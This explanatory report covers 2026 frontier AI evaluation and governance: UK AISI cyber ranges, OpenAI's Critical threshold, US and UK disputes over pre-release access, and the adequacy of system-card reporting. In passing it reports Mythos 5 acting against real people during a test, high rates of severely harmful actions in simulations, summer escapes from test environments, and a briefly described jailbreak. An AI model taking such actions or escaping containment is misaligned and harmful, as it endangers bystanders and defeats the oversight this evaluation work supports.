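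A simulation like this does not harm outsiders if the model misbehaves, which is a large advantage given what happened in July. It is less useful for measuring hacking ability, because an AI model simulating a network may accept an attack that would fail against real software. The institute still needed a cyber range to measure that ability.

### Zero Energy and the Critical threshold

On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. UK AISI had argued in 2024 that state-backed testers can bring national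 security expertise to their evaluations, and the NCSC's review is an example.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

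Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence than three in ten. Even allowing for luck, they imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under these conditions. The result for GPT-6 Astra is slightly less certain because some runs didn't finish. If those runs stopped because the model was stuck, its true success rate was lower.

The conditions still favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. UK AISI had again switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with the released product. In April, it had said it would build ranges with stronger defences, including active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had stronger defences, but nobody was trying to stop the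 attack.

With this range, the institute came closest to ruling on a company's threshold. Constantin reports that it said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The institute's evidence also filled a gap in OpenAI's case. A model reaches Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
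- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

The evidence that OpenAI published on 1 September was mostly about finding and exploiting flaws. The model scored 100% on a public test of building exploits from known flaws, and in expert-led assessments it found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. These results are only partial evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires. Zero Energy tested whole attacks on a network, which is much closer to the other route to the threshold. UK AISI wrote that the models found attack paths it had not intentionally placed, which fits the requirement that the attack be new.

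The institute's testing gave OpenAI's determination some independent support on a point about which OpenAI had published little. But the test did not fully match the threshold, because a single simulated network without defenders is an easier target than many real networks.

The results also support OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, which critics had questioned after the Hugging Face attack. Sol's failures are weaker evidence than Astra's successes, but the two models performed very differently on the same range, and the difference matches where OpenAI had drawn the line between High and Critical.

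UK AISI published its findings too late to inform decisions about whether to use the models when they were released. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but published the results about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. It published the GPT-6 Astra results three months after that model's release. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but until then the public had to rely on the company's account.

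### Why the institute seldom rules on thresholds

Even in December, UK AISI was supporting a determination that OpenAI had already made. One reason for caution is that a company's threshold refers to real-world harm, while the institute's scores come from simulated networks whose limits it knows well. In May, UK AISI wrote that its evidence did not show when AI would reach "any particular capability threshold" or how models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

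UK AISI's role is another likely reason it does not declare thresholds crossed. The UK government set up the institute to provide evidence for policymakers, not to approve or reject models. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* repeated that the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. If it began to declare thresholds crossed, companies and the public might treat it as a regulator, but it would have no power to enforce its rulings.

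UK AISI also relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, because it cannot legally compel anyone to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A company that expected a public ruling against it might stop sharing its models before release. The institute can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, since anyone can download and run them. In July, UK AISI reported that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

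These pressures would matter most if the institute's results contradicted a company that had ruled out reaching a threshold. OpenAI had already announced the more alarming conclusion about Astra, so UK AISI risked little by agreeing. Its 2025 finding on Grok 4 was less welcome news for a developer, and xAI soon deleted it from the model card.

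## Whether governments get to test before release: the access dispute of 2026

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, but it reportedly did not get to test several other models earlier that autumn. Anthropic released one without letting the institute test it, and the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold others from the British until US agencies had tested them. By then the US government was also influencing who could use new models at home, based on evidence it did not publish.

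### The executive order of 2 June

The US government's testing had depended on agreements with the companies. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and wanted it to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating its safety. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

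On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified set of tests for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified.

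The other was a voluntary framework for developers. They could ask the government whether a model in development was covered, and give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They could also work with officials to choose those partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

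The government would set and apply this capability threshold itself, which in principle answers the complaint that companies evaluate their own models. But because the tests are classified, outsiders can't compare the NSA's threshold with OpenAI's High or Critical levels. The threshold also covers only hacking, so it doesn't apply to the biology decisions about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in this part of the work.

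### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a binding export-control directive from the government that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

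Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic. It wrote that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described a possible jailbreak of Fable 5 only verbally. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration, which had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

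According to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The company had said at the launch that it expected narrower jailbreaks to exist.

If Anthropic's account is complete, the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a kind of weakness that probably exists in every released model. Officials may have known of something worse, but they published nothing that would let an outsider judge. The US government had access to Fable 5 before release, so a lack of access can't explain why it acted only afterwards. It lacked a public rule about which test results would be bad enough to block a model.

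Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", though it agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models. It also suggested that officials weren't seriously worried about the model and were pursuing a feud with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. That is speculation, but it is hard to rule out when the evidence is secret.

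The government relaxed the order in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that Lutnick had allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" on the risks in a letter seen by Bloomberg News. The controls on Fable 5 were still in place. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed those too (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and it restored access the next day. Anthropic said the industry needed "a consistent way to assess and fix" such problems, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

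### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still under restriction. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government wanted a limited release. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer the models only to a few organisations vetted by the government. It added that it did not want such vetting to become the long-term norm, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

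OpenAI confirmed the request, but the reason for it rests on unnamed sources. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that one source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. The comparison is plausible, since GPT-5.5 had already matched an earlier Mythos model in one of UK AISI's tests, but it isn't a test result.

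The framework meant to govern such requests did not exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said so in a briefing on the day they confirmed the limited release. The 60-day deadline was still more than a month away.

It is doubtful that OpenAI could have refused. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully require approval of new models without authority from an existing statute or a new law. But export controls gave the administration an existing power to use against Anthropic, and OpenAI received its request two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its best products. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, described the arrangement as "de facto involuntary" licensing, which seems more accurate than "voluntary" given the events of June.

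### A framework that nobody outside can read

Officials met the companies on 4 August to finalise the review process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), citing Axios, reported that the review would cover only closed models, which developers keep under their own control, and that it was unclear whether the White House would ever release the details. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* also reported the limit to closed models, but the claim rests on anonymous accounts of a private meeting. Excluding open models would leave a considerable gap, because UK AISI measured recent ones as only months behind closed models at hacking.

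The administration declined to publish the finished framework, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since publishing them could reveal methods of attack or help developers train their models to pass. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker. Unless it is published, outsiders can't check how long a review may take, or what happens if a developer disputes the result or declines to take part.

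Accounts also differ on how much control the government took. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's two unnamed sources said the government was now deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen these organisations themselves. The White House said participation was voluntary.

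### From CAISI to CAISSI

The government's testing centre was poorly prepared to take on a larger role. In April, the administration dismissed the centre's director within days of hiring him. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change fits Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls the centre the industry's primary contact in the government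 for testing commercial systems. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the centre also has a part in the new framework.

Meanwhile, the White House was taking more control of the centre. Reuters relayed a report in The Information, based on an unnamed official, that three senior staff would move there and report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money.

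The public lost a source of information when the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped. In 2024 the centre's predecessor had published its own scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The centre still publishes guidance on methods, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. Such help is central to the biology thresholds, so the guidance could be useful, but it doesn't show how a particular model performed.

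Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding.

### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

The first sign of trouble in Britain came in September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it beforehand. The Financial Times reported this, citing people familiar with the matter who said the decision had caused concern in the government and the institute. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

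Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from the institute isn't public. The July incident, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people during one of the institute's tests, is a more likely explanation than Mythos 5.1's restriction to selected US organisations. The institute had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident, and the institute had paused its own riskiest tests. But a pause in cyber testing wouldn't explain withholding the model from biology or safeguard tests.

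An independent check of the July problem would have been most useful on Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's own simulations, the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. UK AISI had uncovered the problem in Mythos 5 but could not check the improvement before the release.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official, also unnamed, defended the request as "our policy with every new frontier model".

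If that is true, the policy might also explain the decision about Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so the policy can't have been a complete ban. It could have been a rule that the Americans test first. Even so, the difference might not matter much to a company about to launch, since a British test that has to wait for an American one may not happen until the model is on sale.

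On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account in the Straits Times, notes that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The interruption was probably longer, because the request must have come before Politico reported it. The best public evidence that access returned is the institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

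### Who can insist on a test

The autumn's events were possible because UK AISI has no legal right to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give it that right. The American and European positions are different.

| Body | Can it require access? | Can it stop or reverse a release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | No |
| US government | Not under the June order | Not under the order, but it used export controls against Anthropic |
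| European Commission | Yes, to evaluate general-purpose models | It can restrict or withdraw models on the EU market |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

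These powers are much stronger than Britain's, but they don't create a system of testing before release. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably couldn't insist on examining an unreleased model. It could act after release, as Washington did with Fable 5, but it would do so under published rules, and a company that objected could go to court.

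A British law requiring companies that sell models in Britain to submit them for testing would solve only part of the problem. Developers could no longer opt out as Anthropic reportedly did, but the American government could still forbid them to share their models. The June directive covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, so on its face it applied to British government testers too. A company facing conflicting orders from the two governments might delay its British release.

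### The case for goodwill and the case for law

The best argument for voluntary access is the depth of the testing it has produced. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British testers access that no real attacker would have, and changed their defences in response to the testing. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but could not easily make its engineers talk to testers every day about unfinished software. A company that resented the test could do only what the law required.

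UK AISI seems to have chosen to protect that relationship. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The statement set out which technical practices UK AISI thought developers most urgently needed and how it would work with them and others to develop these, but did not seek to make any of them compulsory. UK AISI had good reason to avoid talk of compulsion because it had just regained its access, although avoiding it was also consistent with the role it had always had.

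The argument for legal powers is that voluntary access is least reliable when testing matters most, since a company that expects a bad result or is in a hurry has a reason to skip the test. Late testing is also less useful. Ticong notes that a review after release can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix the safeguards before anyone uses the model.

Anthropic has made part of this argument itself, writing in its June statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Three months later it reportedly withheld a model from the British testers. Doing so wouldn't contradict the statement, since no such process existed, but a company's support for a future law doesn't guarantee testers access in the meantime.

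After the summer's escapes from test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for measures beyond pre-release testing: mandatory reporting of incidents, powers to investigate them, and more information about how companies use models internally. A right to test models just before launch would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models involved was unreleased.

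The American experience suggests that such a law would need to guarantee more than access. The administration had access to Fable 5 and enough power to take it off the market, yet the public still doesn't know what officials found or what standard they applied. At a minimum, the law would have to give testers enough time before release, set a public standard for blocking a model, and protect testers' right to publish. Voluntary cooperation could then add deeper technical work.

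Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They propose that it help set requirements for testing critical infrastructure, while a separate national body certifies the private firms that do the testing. They also propose that it lead research on subjects such as tracing the actions of AI agents. Several other national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect. These are sensible uses of its staff, but none would have given Britain an independent check on Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it.

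## How much the system cards let a reader check

Government institutes can test unreleased models, and METR can read confidential reports, but everyone else depends mainly on the system card. Someone with only the card can't rerun most of the tests. They can still judge whether the published evidence supports the company's determination, if the company has included the information they need to do so.

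### What a card needs to contain

To check a company's claim about a capability threshold, a reader needs the wording of the threshold and the test results that would have counted as crossing it. If a company doesn't say which results would have counted, it can describe almost any score as reassuring. The reader also needs the scores, an account of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and the company's explanation of why the scores support its conclusion. If outsiders tested the model, the company should name them, report their findings and state whether they approved its summary of their work.

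The cards for five models released between May 2025 and February 2026 differ a good deal on these points.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT Agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Grok 4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the threshold | Given | Paraphrased, without the comparison to 2021 tools | Given | No biology threshold | Given |
| Result that would count as crossing | Given for most biology tests | Human baselines only | Not given | Not given | Three tests to pass, but no passing scores |
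| Scores | Given for most tests | Given for most tests | Given for tests, but not for the experts' estimates | Given for two versions | Given for hacking, but not for autonomy |
| Elicitation | Outlined | Unguarded version specified for some tests | Experts asked about each stage of an attack | Versions then on sale | 16 attempts at each simulated network |
| Why the scores support the conclusion | Explained for the main trial, but not for conflicting tests | Small gains may add up | Rests mainly on unpublished expert estimates | Relies on safeguards instead | Explained for hacking, but not for autonomy |
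| Outside testers | Named | Named | Not named | UK AISI named, then removed | Named |
| Their findings | Given for private testers, but not for governments | Given, but only on safeguards and security for governments | Interim, in general terms | Mostly removed | Given, some with scores |

Anthropic disclosed the most about which results would have worried it, and OpenAI disclosed the most about what outsiders found. The Opus 4 card shows that two of the main biology tests gave conflicting results, so a reader can tell that Anthropic must have used its judgement. The Deep Think card doesn't let a reader tell whether Google's evidence was consistent.

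Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 system card that some of its thresholds and results for weapons tests were too sensitive to publish, but it shared the complete assessment with its outside testers.

It is harder to find out whether the testers approved of what a company wrote about them. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the company credit for naming the outsiders who tested Claude 4, but none for disclosing the terms of their work, such as any payment and who controls the publication of the results. Without the terms, a reader can't interpret a tester's silence. The American and British institutes may have agreed with Anthropic's determination on Opus 4, or they may have disagreed and been unable to say so.

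### Stein-Perlman's argument of June 2025

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His two main complaints were that the companies reported high scores without explaining why the models were still safe, and that they elicited the models' abilities poorly, so the true scores would have been higher.

The essay has examples from all three leading companies:

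- **OpenAI, hacking.** OpenAI considered its models safe partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. But Deep Research, its research tool, had solved 70% of them without using the internet. OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient.
- **Google DeepMind, biology.** Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. The only results it published were from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.
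- **Anthropic, hacking.** Anthropic treated attacks on simulated networks as a key indicator of catastrophic risk. For three networks of 25 to 50 machines, it reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Since Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, Opus 4 must have done very well, yet Anthropic concluded that it was not dangerous.

OpenAI's second, more concrete reason was that its models could not complete realistic network attacks unless someone gave them the solution code. This limitation makes the OpenAI example weaker than the other two.

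Later work strengthens the Google example. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the missing human scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is loose because the experts took a harder version of the test. Google's readers had no way of knowing that the model performed at about expert level, though these results don't prove that it could help someone make a weapon.

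Stein-Perlman also called two of Anthropic's bars for Opus 4 "absurd". One was for the acquisition trial, where the control group scored so well that the ratio indicating significant risk was impossible to reach. The other was for the weapons knowledge test, where a model had to match or beat experts on more than 80% of the questions. If that means matching the average expert's score on each question, a typical expert would probably do so on only about half of them, so a model could know as much as an expert and still fall well below the bar.

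Anthropic also changed its position on a set of laboratory questions without explaining why. With Sonnet 3.7, it had said that the test could no longer rule out danger because it was too easy. It left this out of the Claude 4 card and reported only that the models were below the threshold.

### How much elicitation matters

Stein-Perlman's examples of poor elicitation show how far a score can move when the model stays the same:

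| Test | Company's first figure | Later or outside figure |
|---|---|---|
| Some of METR's AI research tasks, with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (informally "Sonnet 3.6") | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | About 0.15, with one attempt | About 0.72, with several attempts |
| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100%, with better elicitation by other researchers |

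Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain the difference. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, as Meta had concluded, but Meta's test could not support that conclusion. This is worrying because the same method would have missed a dangerous model.

Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking these examples, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that large errors happen, but not how common they are.

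The essay also objects that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although a real user can often try several times and keep the best result. This is a good argument about programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works, but a weaker one about biology. On Anthropic's creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average but 0.81 if only the best of 30 answers counted. Anthropic used the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. In its hacking tests, where success is obvious, it allowed 30 attempts. This distinction seems right, and a reader can assess it only because Anthropic published both the scores and its reasoning.

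Readers who replied to the essay online disagreed about how much this mattered. One defended very high bars, arguing that short tests leave out the long-term memory that real projects require, so a model can score well and still be of limited practical use. That may be true, but a company that holds this view could say so in its system card.

Stein-Perlman was also unsure whether better reports would do much good, and did not expect test results to much affect companies' safeguards or decisions. Opus 4 is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic had just added expensive protections largely because of the model's test results. The essay mainly asked companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds, which Stein-Perlman thought should be easy.

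### The STREAM standard

Two months later, a group that included staff from METR, SecureBio and GovAI turned this kind of complaint into a checklist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The group consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

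Many of the criteria are routine, such as stating how many questions a test has and who graded the answers. Others would tell a reader much more about the decision:

- whether the company chose its cut-off scores before running the test
- what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion
- how long staff had to interpret the results before the release
- whether anyone involved disagreed about what the results meant.

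The paper includes an invented example of good reporting that explains in two sentences what a test can and can't prove. A developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science student, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has them, and would call for more testing.

Reed and colleagues then applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three reports, all published before the standard, because they were among the most detailed available.

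| Report | Most criteria met, at least partly, for any one test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Each company reported some things that the others left out. For the same virology test, Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met fully or in part by at least one of the three reports, so the companies could make much of the improvement just by copying one another.

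None of the companies met the other seven criteria. No report included a sample question, a full description of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Stein-Perlman had asked for such a statement.

Reed and colleagues also show how a small omission can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59% on the virology test, so o3 appeared no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio ran the harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but not that this version might be too easy to reveal a difference between the two models. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. Still, readers would have underestimated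 the improvement in a model that OpenAI had just placed below the High threshold.

These grades involve some judgement. All three authors had helped write the standard they applied, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

A bigger limitation is that STREAM doesn't yet cover trials with human participants or open-ended questioning by experts, which were the most informative parts of the evidence on Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. A company could therefore earn a perfect score while saying almost nothing about the decisive evidence. McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard measures only reporting. A thorough report can score well even if the test was badly designed or the model is dangerous.

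### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford's annual index covers more companies in less depth. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, five of which concern how companies assess risk. The companies averaged 32% on those five.

| Company and model | Score on the five risk indicators |
|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% |
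| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 60% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 60% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 20% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% |

Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI both tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Only those four and Amazon disclosed which outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.

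IBM's tests probably contained little that would help anyone build a weapon, so it had less reason than the other companies to keep them secret. Its perfect score therefore doesn't mean the others could easily have done the same.

The index is also of limited use for judging threshold determinations. It gave Anthropic credit for disclosing its risk thresholds because the company had published what they were and what crossing them would trigger. Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic had not explained how it decided whether a model had crossed them, and the index has no indicator for that.

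The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues present this as a decline in transparency, and some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. But Stanford also replaced 55 indicators and made others stricter, so harder criteria probably explain part of the fall. The low score for risk reporting is better evidence of a problem than the fall in the average.

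### When secrecy is justified

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. A weapons test may contain instructions that would help an attacker. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well by memorizing the answers. Anthropic gave Stanford CRFM both reasons for keeping some of its tests private. Reed and colleagues add that a full account of elicitation might reveal commercially valuable techniques or help attackers draw more capability from a model.

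These reasons justify keeping most test questions and some elicitation methods secret, but they don't justify most of the gaps in the five cards. An attacker gains nothing from learning whether a tester approved a summary, and knowing a test's passing score doesn't let a model cheat on it. Passing scores might occasionally be sensitive, since they could reveal which step of making a weapon a model is best at helping with. But Anthropic published passing scores for most of its biology tests without naming the pathogens involved, so OpenAI and Google could probably have done the same.

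Companies can also disclose part of a sensitive item. In 2024, OpenAI published redacted sample questions from a biological threat study, and a single example would reveal very little about a large test. Eight of the 13 companies in Stanford's index also described how they protect their models' weights. Wan and colleagues believe that companies can do this in the detail the index requires with little or no loss of security.

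If information is too dangerous to publish, STREAM allows a company to show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body in its report. Anthropic shared the evidence it withheld from the Opus 4 system card with two government institutes, but the card has no statement from either on whether that evidence supported the decision. METR later provided something similar when it assessed the redactions in Anthropic's risk reports.

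The value of an outside reviewer's statement depends on the reviewer's independence and how much access they had. Still, readers would have learned more from one sentence by UK AISI confirming that it had seen the missing results and found them consistent with the system card than from the two paragraphs Anthropic published.

### What the law requires companies to disclose about outside testers

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". They must also describe in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

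The law doesn't require a company to name the evaluators, publish their findings or get their approval for a summary. Google's description of unnamed groups that tested Deep Think might well have satisfied it, and so might xAI's reference to "third-party testing" after xAI removed UK AISI's name. Companies can also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Under that rule, readers of several of the 2025 cards would at least have known that something was missing.

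The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more of its signatories, but mostly in private. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. They send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including any available reports from the outside evaluators or, if they used none, a justification.

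The code also leaves evaluators in control of publishing their own findings. This addresses a main weakness of the system cards, in which the company usually decides what readers learn about a tester's work. But the public may see only a summary of the report. Companies have to publish that summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, and they can remove sensitive material from it. A European official may therefore be able to read an evaluator's full report while everyone else gets a high-level description.

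Neither set of rules gives the public the right to know whether the evaluators agreed with the company's determination.

### Two cards from September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published a single card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra protections that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and hacking. A reader has to check which version each result describes, because a low score for Fable 5.1 might be due to its protections, whereas the same score for an unguarded version would be evidence that the model lacks the ability.

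Anthropic had also moved its fullest argument about danger out of the card and into its periodic risk reports. The latest report, published in August, covered only the period up to July, so a reader checking a claim about the new models would have to decide how much of its argument still applied. Press reports say Anthropic didn't let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. If so, the card could not include pre-release findings from the institute.

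OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic's card came out. This time OpenAI made a definite determination, so readers could compare its evidence with the wording of the Critical threshold. In the revised card of 9 September, OpenAI also explained how one test of the model's behaviour related to its training. This matters for interpreting a good score, because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and behave differently elsewhere.

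The best outside evidence on Astra came after that revision, in the reports UK AISI published in late September and December. Someone who read only the September card would have missed the strongest independent support for OpenAI's determination and a good reason to doubt OpenAI's claims about the model's behaviour.

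## What the safety ratings measure

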